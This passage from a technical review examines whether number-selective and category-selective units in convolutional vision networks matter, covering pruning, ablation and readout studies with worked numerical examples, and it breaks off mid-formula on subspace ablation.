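The pruning result does justify a limited claim. If the retained set contains no number detectors, the layer can match the target as well as that set does without them. The clearest case is the last layer of the number-trained CORnet-S, which had no detectors to begin with, so any match with the target came from other units. In layers where the retained set includes detectors, even this limited claim requires removing them from the set and recomputing the score.

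The second step of the pruning procedure removes each unit in turn, so it is a series of ablations. Its results could be used to compare the average importance of number detectors with that of other units, but the paper reports only which units pruning kept. A fuller test would remove all the detectors at once, in case they share information, and compare the loss with that from removing matched random groups. Each layer has so few detectors that the loss would probably be small whatever their role, so a test using a more lenient criterion for detectors would be more informative.

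### Scores without a readout

An RSA score also doesn't measure how accurately a readout could identify number. In the example, all three units together score −0.50, yet a readout using only A could identify every display without error. Conversely, if A's responses were a hundred times smaller, its correlation with the target would still be perfect, but a little noise would make the three numerosities impossible to tell apart.

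Truong and colleagues' averages over 100 images remove most of this noise, but a readout works from one image at a time, so the noise still affects its output. A set of units could therefore match the target table well and still support poor judgements of individual images. For the same reason, the pruning result does not contradict Nasr and Nieder's finding that silencing tuned units impaired a fixed readout with no other inputs.

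Truong's thesis concludes more broadly from the pruning study that the match with human-like number structure emerges from the whole population of units, not from isolated, specialised ones. The results for the last layer of CORnet-S fit this conclusion poorly, because pruning kept only 37, 66 and 424 of its 32,768 units in the three versions of the network. If these small groups still showed this match on new displays, they might well count as specialised for number, even though their members failed a test that excludes any unit with a detectable response to dot size or spread.

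The study also leaves Karami's original puzzle open, because it compared the pruned layers with a theoretical table and not with the brain recordings. The table arranges numerosities along a straight line, but Karami found a curved arrangement in association areas, so the units that best fit the table may not be the ones that most resemble those areas. *Distinct neural representational geometries of numerosity in early visual and association regions* (Karami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two kinds of region by how they arrange numerosities.

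In their second study, Tarigopula and colleagues pruned a network to match activity in a brain region, which improved predictions of that region's similarity structure for new images. Pruning CORnet to match the recordings from association areas would show whether it contains a more brain-like subset of units and whether that subset includes number detectors. Karami, Truong and Piazza (2025) approached the mismatch differently in *Investigation of Numerosity Representation in Convolution Neural Networks*, comparing networks trained on synthetic and naturalistic images to see how the training data affect their representation of number.

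## Reading number from networks with few or no number detectors

Truong and colleagues scored networks with RSA, which cannot show whether a readout would get the right number from a network with hardly any number detectors. Brandes and colleagues trained two networks to report how many objects a picture contains. Both did this well, although fewer than one unit in 500 passed the selectivity test.

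### Everyday objects instead of dots

Zhang and Wu had tested their object-trained network on dots, which are unlike the photographs it learned from. Brandes and colleagues suspected that such a network might represent number in a way that shows up only with more natural pictures. They trained and tested on rendered images of everyday items, such as bottles, milk cartons and doughnuts, with the same 16 numerosities as the 2019 study.

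The researchers based their networks on the eight-layer design from 2019. One kind of network learned to name the objects, another learned to report their number, and a third learned both tasks. They trained four copies of each.

The training images showed ten kinds of object. The more objects an image contained, the smaller they were, so that their total area stayed constant. A network could therefore judge number from object size, so the researchers added a test set with the same objects but without the shrinking. Another test set showed ten new kinds of object, scaled in the same way as the training objects.

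### How well the networks identified number

The study reports performance as F1 scores. For a single numerosity, such as six, precision is the share of the network's "six" answers that are right, and recall is the share of six-object images that it labels "six". F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a network answers "six" for 100 images and is right about 60 of them, and the test includes 80 six-object images. Its precision for six is 0.60 (60/100), its recall is 0.75 (60/80), and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. Brandes and colleagues averaged F1 over the 16 numerosities. A perfect network would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.06.

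| Network trained on | Selective units in last layer | F1 for number, training objects | F1 for number, average of three image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 (0.39%) | No output for number | No output for number |
| Number | 19 (0.05%) | 0.639 | 0.572 |
| Both | 71 (0.19%) | 0.687 | 0.591 |

The averages imply that both number-trained networks had an F1 of about 0.54 across the two other image sets. That is a good result for 16 closely spaced numerosities, because even a near miss, such as answering 28 for 30, counts as an error under F1.

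For individual numerosities, shrinking the objects changed the networks' scores significantly only for displays of two objects, so the networks were not relying mainly on object size. Scores on unseen objects were significantly lower than on the same-size set for most numerosities between 6 and 20, so the networks generalised only partly.

The researchers trained a separate decoder on each layer of three networks, one of each kind. In the two number-trained networks, decoding improved markedly in deeper layers. It improved less in the object-trained network, which had the most selective units but the worst decoding of number. The study describes that network's performance as poor in every layer.

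### Selective units at the ends of the range

The selective units in the number-trained network preferred only 28 or 30 objects, mostly 30. In the other two networks, more than 70 per cent of the selective units preferred a single object. Since a summation unit always prefers one end of the tested range, many of these units could be summation units rather than tuned ones. The selective units' preferences did not cover the whole range in any of the three networks.

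The counts are doubtful because all three are below the test's chance level of about 370 units, and units in the same feature map tend to pass or fail together. With 49 units per map, the object-trained network's 147 selective units could in principle come from three maps, and the number-trained network's 19 from one. The order of the three networks in the table may therefore reflect a few filters rather than a difference in how much the networks rely on number tuning.

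The test probably also excludes the units that matter most in these networks. Performance fell on unseen objects, so the activity behind the output must have varied with the type of object. With 16,000 images, even a slight effect of object type would disqualify a unit that tracks number closely.

The decoder for the last layer had 768 inputs, one per feature map, so it evidently did not take the 37,632 units as separate inputs. Pooling a map over its positions can produce a far better measure of number than any unit in it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if an object is at its position and 0 otherwise, and each object occupies a different position chosen at random. The sum of the map's 49 units then equals the number of objects. Across the 16 numerosities, number explains all of the variation in that sum but only 16 per cent of that in any one unit. If the outputs were also slightly weaker for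 some kinds of object, every unit could fail the selectivity test while the sum remained a good measure of number.

Brandes and colleagues suggest a population code of this general type. They point to models in which each unit is excited by the centre of a small region and inhibited by its surroundings, including *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park and Huber, 2022). In these models, the units' collective activity approximates number, although no unit is tuned to a particular number. The earlier models used dots, however, and nobody has shown that the networks trained on everyday objects work this way.

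### A dissociation without an ablation

Brandes and colleagues compared networks without removing any units. Some networks with very few selective units performed well on number, while the network with the most performed poorly. This shows that a network can identify number well without many number detectors, at least as defined by the strict test.

It doesn't show that number detectors are unimportant in a network that has many of them, such as the one Zhang and Wu trained to identify numbers of dots. A readout of that network might depend heavily on selective units. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* (2021) provides a reason to take this possibility seriously, though its evidence is also correlational. It compared a convolutional network with another type of network on exact number, and attributed a clear difference in performance to how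 specific the unit responses were in the last hidden layer.

Ablating the 19 selective units in the number-trained network would probably reveal little because, as with the 50 or so persistent units in the 2023 study, removing so few would hardly affect performance whatever they encoded. A more informative experiment would be to rank whole feature maps by the share of their variation that number explains, remove the highest-ranked ones, and compare the drop in performance with the drop after removing random maps of similar average activity.

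### From dots to photorealistic scenes

Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, also replaced dots with more natural images, generating photorealistic scenes with varied objects and settings. They could decode number across these changes from the distributed activity of networks trained to recognise objects. Untrained networks failed to discriminate the numbers and appeared to encode simple visual statistics of the scene instead.

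On dot displays, by contrast, Cho and colleagues' untrained AlexNet compared numbers almost as well as the trained one. The unlearned visual features that work for dots are evidently much less useful for judging number in varied scenes. Chapalain and colleagues therefore caution against using untrained networks as models of early numerical abilities.

In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks and humans* (2023), Wu, Ge and colleagues studied an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. They measured the activity of its 1,000 output units, which stand for object categories, in response to 28,000 photographs with one to seven labelled objects. As the number of objects grew, the units' average activity increased and varied less from picture to picture. A simple network could decode number from this pattern.

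The pattern also appeared with mosaics of one to seven pictures, but not when Wu and colleagues showed the mosaics to an untrained AlexNet. They argue that each object weakly activates many categories besides its own, and that these weak responses add up. The signal may not depend only on objects, though, because photographs with more labelled objects are probably more cluttered, and in another of the study's tests, oval patches of white noise produced the same trend as cut-out objects.

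These studies leave open what happens to number detectors identified with dot displays. According to Brandes and colleagues, these units did not support above-chance decoding of number in Chapalain and colleagues' realistic images. If so, the units detected something that correlated with number in the dot displays but not in the realistic images.

Number tuning in the human brain seems to transfer better. Hofstetter and Dumoulin (2022), in *Assessing the ecological validity of numerosity-selective neuronal populations with real-world natural scenes*, found that neural populations tuned to particular numbers of dots also responded to the number of items in natural images. Each population contains many neurons, however, so the result doesn't show that individual neurons keep their tuning. The closest comparison in a network would be to pool many units with the same preferred numerosity before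 testing them on scenes.

### How removing units can improve a readout

Brandes and colleagues also report that excluding number-selective units improved decoding in Chapalain and colleagues' object-trained network. They give no figures and do not say whether the decoder was refitted. Even units that carry information about number can make a readout worse, in at least two ways, so the result does not show that the selective units are uninformative.

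Overfitting is one reason a readout refitted to fewer units could do better than one with access to all of them. An overfitted readout has learned chance features of its training images. With unlimited training images, the larger readout would do at least as well, because it could give the extra units no weight. With few images, fitting cannot accurately determine which units deserve weight.

Suppose that a readout has to tell four objects from eight in natural scenes using 600 units, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A test with dots has labelled 500 of them selective. In scenes, the average responses of these 500 units to four and eight objects differ by only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the other 100. As in the earlier example with 100 inputs, the readout multiplies each unit's activity by the difference between its two averages, but it now has to estimate those differences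 from m training images of each numerosity. To a good approximation,

d' = D² / √(D² + 2N/m)

where N is the number of units and D² is the sum of their squared true differences. The term 2N/m is the cost of estimation errors, and it grows with every unit added. The selective units contribute 5 to D², and the other units contribute 9.

| Training images per numerosity | Accuracy with all 600 units | Accuracy without the 500 selective units |
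|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 93% |

With 20 images, the typical error in each estimated difference is 0.32, three times the true difference in a selective unit. Removing the selective units then improves the readout, even though they contribute more than a third of D². With 2,000 images, removing them makes the readout worse.

The other way is a mismatch between training and test images. Suppose an experimenter takes the 100-input readout from the example and tests it on unfamiliar scenes, where the 90 weak units behave as before but the ten selective units average 0.5 whether the scene holds four objects or eight. The readout still gives the selective units the largest weights, so they add a lot of noise and no signal. Removing them raises its accuracy from 83 to 92.3 per cent, whereas removing them made the readout worse on the original images.

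An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding training images of the same kind. A gain due to overfitting should shrink and eventually reverse, as in the table, while a gain due to mismatch should persist. Testing on new images of familiar objects and scenes would also help, because overfitting would still hurt the full readout there but a mismatch between kinds of scene would not. The experimenter could also remove random groups of units that are the same size and equally uninformative about scenes. This should help just as much if the benefit came only from having fewer inputs.

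The failure to decode number from the dot-selected units alone suggests that they contributed little usable signal in scenes, so removing them may mostly have removed noise. This isn't conclusive, because a unit that is useless by itself can still help a readout cancel noise in other units. The exclusion result doesn't conflict with Nasr and Nieder's silencing experiment, which used dots for both selection and testing, because the excluded units were selected with dots but tested with scenes. To find out whether selective units matter for judging number in scenes, an experimenter would need to select them with one set of scenes and test them with another.

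### Six numerosities or sixteen

The two studies appear to disagree about whether learning to recognise objects produces a representation of number. Chapalain and colleagues found such a representation in object-trained networks, but Brandes and colleagues call their results "strong evidence" that object training alone is insufficient. They also acknowledge that the difference could come from task difficulty, because their decoder had to choose among 16 closely spaced numerosities, while the other study used six broadly spaced ones.

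This could explain a large difference in scores. Suppose a network's estimates of number have errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.25 (roughly a quarter either way). A readout that picks the nearest option would be right 86 per cent of the time if the options were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It would be right only 36 per cent of the time with Brandes and colleagues' 16 numerosities. A network could therefore get a low score on the harder task even if it estimates approximate number fairly well.

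The same calculation predicts 11 per cent accuracy for 28 objects and 55 per cent for 30, since every overestimate of 30 ends up as 30. Brandes and colleagues found a similar edge effect, with performance declining as the number of objects grew but rising again for the two highest numbers.

Training may also contribute to the disagreement. The object-trained network in the 2025 study learned only ten kinds of object, compared with 1,000 categories in the 2019 study. It was trained to give the same answer for one doughnut as for thirty, which may have led it to discard number. The number-trained network showed roughly the reverse pattern, with object identity decodable in early layers, particularly the second, but not in later ones. Retesting the object-trained network on six widely spaced numerosities would show how much of the disagreement is due to the test. If decoding remained poor, the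 network's narrow training would be the more likely explanation.

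## What happens when object-selective units are removed

Brandes and colleagues did not remove any units, and in most other experiments on number, the experimenters supplied the readout. Object recognition is a more direct test of whether selective units matter, because a network trained to name objects has its own output for the task. Early results from 2018 to 2022 seemed to conflict, partly because some researchers measured damage across all classes and others measured it class by class.

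### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience to measure how strongly a feature map prefers one class. They averaged the map's activity over its positions and over the test images in each class, and then calculated

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

A map that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for the other classes scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the average is the same for every class, and a score of 1 means the map is active for only one. The index measures how strong a preference is, whereas the analysis of variance used to identify most number detectors tests whether a preference is statistically detectable.

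The researchers then set one map at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss increased on test images. Loss measures error and also reflects how confident the network was in each answer. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, where they removed single units instead of maps, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the network trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective maps tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, removing highly selective maps also did no more damage than removing others.

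Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage, since selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional networks and removing maps from early layers did more damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore looked at each layer separately and found that most of the negative relationship came from early layers. In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, but cautioned that they had studied selectivity for classes and not for simpler visual features. This caution applies to a number detector in a network trained to name objects, because the detector is not selective for any of the network's classes.

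The index also suits unordered classes better than numbers. In the earlier example with five groups of units, each group responded with 1 to its preferred numerosity and with 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to numerosities one to four steps away. The groups tuned to zero and to two are equally sharply tuned, but the first scores 0.67 on the index and the second only 0.48, because two has close neighbours on both sides and zero has them on only one.

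### One feature map and 365 kinds of scene

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure of damage. They studied several networks, including an AlexNet trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. One feature map in the AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Setting this map to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

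The test set held 200 images of each of the 365 scenes, or 73,000 in all. The network therefore classified 46 fewer images of youth hostels correctly, and 30 fewer of bedrooms. Those 76 images make up about half of the overall loss of roughly 146, though rounding in the two overall accuracies makes that share uncertain. They are only 0.1 per cent of the test set. Overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies, so a drop in one class lowers it by only 1/365 of that drop.

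Removing maps other than the bed map also lowered accuracy on particular classes. Removing a map that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that class by 50 percentage points. For more than half of the maps in the last convolutional layer, removing that map alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although removing any single map in the three layers examined changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

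Part of these drops could be chance, because some class will always come out worst. If removing a map changed whether the network was right on a random 5 per cent of images, with gains as likely as losses, ten images would change in a typical class. The net change would have a standard deviation of about three images, or 1.6 points, and the worst of 365 classes would lose about 5 points. Chance on that scale cannot explain losses of 15, 23 or 50 points, and the classes with these losses usually matched what the map responded to.

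Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective maps tended to reduce overall accuracy less. But it also reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected class, so the two studies are compatible. Selectivity also helped to identify that class. Given a map's selectivity for each of the 365 scenes, a simple classifier correctly predicted which scene would lose the most accuracy 38 per cent of the time, in networks it had not been trained on.

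Removing a single map did much less damage to any class when the researchers had trained the last convolutional layer with dropout, which silenced a random half of its maps at each training step.

Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of maps. For each scene, they repeatedly removed the map whose removal reduced accuracy on that scene most. Removing five maps this way lowered accuracy on the scene by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had a negligible effect. Since the researchers chose these maps by how much their removal reduced accuracy, the large losses show that the network relied on a few maps for each scene, but not that those maps were the most selective.

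### Units whose removal improved recognition

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) reported that removing a selective unit could improve recognition slightly. They removed units from fully connected layers in AlexNet and VGG-19. These layers come after the convolutional ones and have no feature maps. They measured selectivity across 1,000 categories, using almost the same index as Morcos and colleagues.

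Across the 4,096 units in one layer of AlexNet, deleting more selective units tended to do less damage (correlation −0.43). For example, deleting a unit with a selectivity index of 0.96 reduced the loss by 0.05 per cent, while deleting one with an index of 0.71 increased it by 0.29 per cent. The correlation was only −0.09 in the next layer. VGG-19 showed a similar pattern.

These results don't mean that selective units are generally harmful. The first of these layers has 2,048 units with above-median selectivity, and 597 of them (29 per cent) improved the loss when deleted. Deleting these units typically made recognition of their own preferred category slightly worse and recognition of the other categories slightly better.

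In a network with 1,000 categories, deleting a unit can lower the average loss even if it greatly raises the loss for the unit's preferred category. Suppose the deletion raises the loss by 1 for that category and lowers it by 0.002 for every other category. If the 1,000 categories are equally common, the average loss falls by about 0.001, so the unit appears harmful. With the same effects and only five categories, the average loss rises by about 0.2, so the unit appears useful.

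The index can also be high because a unit is rarely active. For example, a unit might output 10 on a random tenth of images, regardless of category, and 0 on the rest. Its average output would be 1. Kanda and colleagues used five images per category, so by chance about nine of the 1,000 categories would contain three or more images that activate the unit. The top category would average at least 6, giving an index of at least (6 − 1) / (6 + 1), or 0.71, the same as their unselective example. Deleting such a unit would do little harm on most images because it already outputs 0 on them. Some of the negative correlation may therefore reflect how rarely units are active, and damage did correlate slightly more strongly with a direct measure of sparse activity (−0.51) than with the selectivity index.

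When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, networks that kept a mixture of more and less selective units performed better than networks that kept only one kind. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar change in 2018 results from Amjad and colleagues. They too found that selectivity did not predict importance when they removed one unit at a time, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

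*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests redundancy as a reason for this difference, since other units can compensate for the loss of one. It also points out that ablating a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. The researchers therefore penalised class selectivity during training to test whether a network could learn without it. The 2023 ablation of persistent number units likewise did not show whether a network needs to learn number units.

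### Selectivity combined with activity

By 2022 it was clear that a unit's selectivity alone was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding the unit's average activity would improve the prediction in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet.

For a given class, such as bookcases, the researchers sorted the units of each layer into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by average activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. They also trained a linear probe to identify the class from each group alone.

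In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active caused the most damage on average. Few other groups mattered much in AlexNet and VGG16, but some did in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, including highly active but less selective groups in MobileNetV2. The damage varied widely between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the rank of bookcases by nearly 300 places, but removing a group from any layer never lowered the rank of the junco, a small bird, by more than 60.

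The linear probes identified a class well from units that responded strongly to it, and also from units that responded more to everything else. Removing the second kind of unit did not impair recognition of the class. Hayne and colleagues concluded that the units picked by probes and those picked by ablation are only weakly related.

A probe can learn to treat a particular unit's silence as evidence for a bookcase. Zero ablation cannot reveal this contribution, because the unit is already silent when the image shows a bookcase. Mean ablation might, because it would make the unit active on those images. This limitation of zero ablation may also explain why silencing Nasr and Nieder's control units did not affect recognition of empty displays.

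Hayne and colleagues also defined selectivity as a difference between averages, whereas Morcos and colleagues used a ratio. Suppose that map X averages 0.2 for waterfalls and 0 for other scenes, while map Y averages 5 for waterfalls and 3 for other scenes. X scores higher on the ratio index (1 against 0.25), but Y scores higher on the difference (2 against 0.2). If the next layer gives both maps the same weight, Y contributes ten times as much to telling waterfalls from other scenes, and zeroing it removes 25 times as much activity on waterfall images. The difference partly reflects how active a map is, which may help explain why Hayne and colleagues found a clearer role for selective units.

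### Specialised units for faces

Work on face recognition provides strong evidence that a network can depend on a specialised group of units. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG-16 network to recognise both faces and objects. The network developed largely separate filters for the two tasks, and removing the filters most important for faces hurt face recognition more than object recognition.

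In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) removed filters from the last convolutional layer of this network, which had learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. Removing the 20 per cent of filters whose loss most impaired face recognition lowered face accuracy from 92.5 to 30.5 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent whose loss most impaired object recognition lowered object accuracy from 52.3 to 21.2 per cent.

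In both studies, the researchers chose filters by how much removing them impaired each task, not by how selectively they responded to faces. It is therefore unsurprising that the chosen filters matter for faces, but informative that they matter much less for objects. The result does not show whether researchers could have found these filters from their responses, which is how they find number detectors.

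In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) tested this directly in the same network. They ranked filters in the last convolutional layer by four standard measures of face selectivity and compared each ranking with the damage from removing the filters. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29, for a measure based on the ratio of responses to faces and other images. Measures based on statistical tests produced rankings that were similar to one another but different from that of the ratio-based measure.

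The proportion of a layer's units classed as selective also depended on the measure, reaching 20 per cent with one and no more than 3 per cent with the other three. Lado and Dobs trained a new readout to identify 100 people from 96 filters chosen by each measure, and accuracy was similar for all four sets. A readout trained on selected units can evidently do well even if the selection is a poor guide to what the original network relies on. The same caution applies to the readout that Nasr and colleagues trained on number detectors alone.

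Even filters chosen for their importance to a network may not be necessary for the task. Miao and Dobs permanently removed the face filters and retrained the rest of the network on both tasks. Face recognition recovered fully, even when they had also removed the object filters. Retraining the network is a more drastic change than refitting a readout, because earlier layers can also learn to supply different information. The researchers did not establish whether new specialised face filters had replaced the old ones or face recognition had become more widely distributed across the network.

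Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) did choose units by selectivity in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained an AlexNet without labels to treat altered versions of one photograph as alike and different photographs as distinct. Using a separate set of pictures, they identified units that responded significantly more to faces than to bodies, scenes, words or objects, and did the same for the other categories. They then added a readout for the 1,000 ImageNet categories and silenced the units selective for one category at a time, in all layers.

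ImageNet has no category for faces, but silencing the face-selective units badly impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. The ten most affected categories lost an average of 53.2 points. When the researchers silenced scene-selective units instead, the same ten categories gained 2.4 points. To keep chance from exaggerating the losses, they identified the most affected categories with one set of images and measured the loss with another.

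The more strongly a category had activated a set of selective units, the more accuracy on it fell when those units were removed (an average correlation of −0.57 between activity and change in accuracy). Removing random groups with the same number of units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between categories. This rules out group size as the explanation, but the random groups were not matched for activity. Their average activity probably varied less from category to category, which would make any correlation harder to detect.

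Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, used a design closer to that of the number studies. They took a VGG-16 trained on objects and replaced its output with a readout for one emotional category (pleasant, neutral or unpleasant). They zeroed feature maps that preferred that category in two collections of photographs. In the most affected layer, the F1 score for unpleasant images in one collection fell from 0.62 to 0.13, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen maps had almost no effect.

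An F1 of 0.13 suggests that the readout had almost stopped labelling images "unpleasant". If at least a third of its "unpleasant" labels were correct, it identified no more than about 8 per cent of the unpleasant images. Zero ablation can have this effect by leaving a readout's threshold in the wrong place, as in the earlier example with 100 inputs, so the fall in F1 may overstate how much information about emotion the network lost.

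Whether the units are necessary also depends on what the experimenter wants them to explain. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) identified category-selective units in 35 networks and used them to predict activity in the corresponding regions of the human brain. Lesion tests showed that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the predictions. They could still be necessary for recognising objects, which the study did not test.

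### Running the same tests on number

A drop in accuracy on one category lowers the average more in number experiments than in object recognition, because there are fewer possible answers. The table shows how much overall accuracy would fall if an ablation lowered accuracy on one category by 23 points, as with the youth hostels, and left the others unchanged.

| Task | Equally common categories | Fall in overall accuracy |
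|---|---|---|
| Nasr and Nieder's readout (2021) | 5 | 4.6 points |
| Mistry and colleagues' network (2023) | 9 | 2.6 points |
| Brandes and colleagues' networks (2025) | 16 | 1.4 points |
| Zhou and colleagues' scene network (2018) | 365 | 0.06 points |

In Mistry and colleagues' final result, the network was still right on 99.7 per cent of images without the persistent units. That average could hide almost no damage to any one numerosity. If the nine numerosities were equally common, accuracy on each was at least 97.3 per cent, even if all the errors fell on one. The 2019 ablation of summation units is less clear because those units preferred either 1 or 30 dots. Accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81 to 77 per cent overall, but the losses could have been much larger at the ends of the range.

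Measuring accuracy for each numerosity, as Nasr and Nieder did, solves only part of this problem. If an ablation stops a readout from outputting "six", accuracy may improve on images of five and seven items because the readout no longer misclassifies them as six. Experimenters should therefore also report how often the readout outputs each number incorrectly. The size of the errors matters too, because misclassifying six items as seven suggests a loss of precision, while misclassifying them as thirty suggests that the ablation has sent the readout a false signal.

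Overlap between neighbouring tuning curves also complicates the choice of which units to remove together. Units tuned to five and seven respond to six items as well, so they may compensate when the units tuned to six are removed. An experimenter could remove the units tuned to six, then those tuned to five through seven, and so on, and compare the drop in performance at each step with the drop from removing the same number of random units.

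Hayne and colleagues' results strengthen the case for control groups that match the tuned units in activity at the preferred numerosity, not just on average. Suppose units tuned to six have an average activity of 2 on six-item images and 0.5 on the rest. A suitable control group would not be selective for number, and would average 2 on six-item images and about 2 on the rest. Zeroing either group removes the same amount of activity on six-item images, so if both ablations impair recognition of six equally, the lost activity alone may explain the damage. Mean ablation can then distinguish the two groups, because it removes the tuned units' extra response to six but leaves the control units' average activity almost unchanged at every numerosity.

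## Removing directions of population activity instead of units

Silencing a unit removes all the information it carries, including any about quantities other than number. An experimenter can instead keep every unit and remove one pattern of joint activity across them. Cho and colleagues did this in AlexNet and 11 other networks to find out whether training on photographs helps a network keep number separate from proportion (in their displays, the share of dots that are white).

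### When number and proportion conflict

Training made little difference to AlexNet's share of number-selective units (7.7 per cent before and 5.7 per cent after) or to its accuracy at comparing numerosities (84.5 and 85.4 per cent). Both accuracies came from a readout that received input from only 256 units, all of them number-selective. The similar scores therefore show that these units were about equally useful for the task before and after training, but they don't show that the whole layer was.

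For a harder test, the researchers showed the networks white and black dots and gave a new readout all 43,264 units in the layer. The readout had to choose which of two displays had the larger proportion of white dots, when the proportions differed by about a sixth. In 640 of the 800 test pairs, the display with the larger proportion also had more white dots. In the other 160, proportion conflicted with the number of white dots, as when one display has 3 white dots out of 6 and the other 4 out of 12. On these pairs the readout was right 49.9 per cent of the time with the untrained network and 60.6 per cent with the trained one. When proportion conflicted with the total number of dots instead, the figures were 51.6 and 61.2 per cent.

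The readout was right on 49.9 per cent of the pairs where proportion and the number of white dots conflicted, and on 76.9 per cent of the pairs where they agreed. It was probably using both cues, which cancelled out when they conflicted, rather than guessing. A high score on conflicting pairs can also be misleading. With an AlexNet trained on images of random noise, the readout was right on 72.5 per cent of the conflicting pairs but only 52.3 per cent of the pairs where the cues agreed.

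The two tests used different units as well as different tasks, so they cannot show whether the benefit of training lies outside the number detectors. Repeating the conflict test with only the selective units would help settle this. Training did make number easier to read from the whole layer when the task was hard enough. A linear decoder's accuracy at identifying the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, rose from 21.4 per cent before training to 29.2 per cent after.

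### Directions in the activity of two units

Suppose units A and B both have an average activity of 5. Each step up in number raises both by 1, while each step up in proportion raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. If we plot A's activity horizontally and B's vertically, each display is a point on a plane. Changes in number move the point along one diagonal, and changes in proportion move it along the other. Each diagonal is a one-dimensional subspace of the activity. Both units respond to proportion, so neither is a number detector, but the sum of their activities depends only on number.

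A display that is one step above average in number and two steps above average in proportion produces 8 in A and 4 in B. Removing the proportion subspace moves the point along the proportion diagonal to (6, 6). The sum is still 12, so a readout of number that uses the sum is unaffected. Mean ablation of A would leave (5, 4), and the value of B alone does not distinguish a display with fewer dots from one with a higher proportion of white dots. Mean ablation of a unit also removes a subspace, the one along that unit's own axis.

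In this example the two directions are at right angles. Now suppose that proportion raises only A, while number still raises both units. B is then a number detector, and the angle between the two directions is 45 degrees. Removing the proportion subspace fixes A at 5, which also removes A's response to number. The sum of A and B then rises by only 1 for each step in number, instead of 2. A readout that used B alone would be unaffected, so the damage depends on how the readout weights the units as well as on the angle. A readout might use both units if they were noisy, because averaging reduces noise, even though proportion would then affect the result through A.

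### Finding the two subspaces

Cho and colleagues used 18,000 images covering all 495 combinations of white and black dots with a total of 1 to 30. To find the number subspace, they averaged the layer's activity over all images with the same total, whatever the proportion of white dots. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the 30 resulting patterns. They found the proportion subspace the same way, using seven averages for proportions of white dots from zero to one in steps of a sixth.

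In AlexNet they kept one direction for number and two for proportion. These directions captured more than 90 per cent of the variation among the averages in most versions of AlexNet. In the other 11 networks they kept two directions for each quantity.

The researchers measured the separation of the two quantities in two ways. One was the principal angle, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. At 0 degrees the subspaces share a direction, and at 90 degrees they are completely separate.

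Overlap measures how much the responses to different combinations of number and proportion intermingle. For each combination, the researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the responses within the two subspaces taken together. They then calculated a coefficient for every pair of distributions, which is 1 if the two are identical and close to 0 if they barely meet. For two bell curves of equal width in one dimension, the coefficient is

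overlap = exp(−d'²/8)

where d' is the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation, as before. The readout with 100 inputs had a d' of 4.25, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.10. A d' of 1 corresponds to 0.88.

Training on photographs widened the angle and reduced the overlap in all 12 networks, although in one the angle grew only from 18.1 to 18.8 degrees. Photographs and category labels were not essential for widening the angle, since the widest in any version of AlexNet, 58.3 degrees, came from training without labels on computer-generated patterns. Training on photographs with shuffled labels reduced the angle from 5.8 degrees in the untrained network to 1.8 degrees.

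The displays may account for a little of the alignment between the subspaces. If all 495 combinations were weighted equally, displays at the two extremes of proportion would contain 18.8 dots on average, compared with 20.4 for the rest. The averages for proportion could therefore include some of the effect of number.

### Removing one quantity to test the other

To remove a subspace, Cho and colleagues used the formula

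x_ablated = x − VVᵀ(x − μ)

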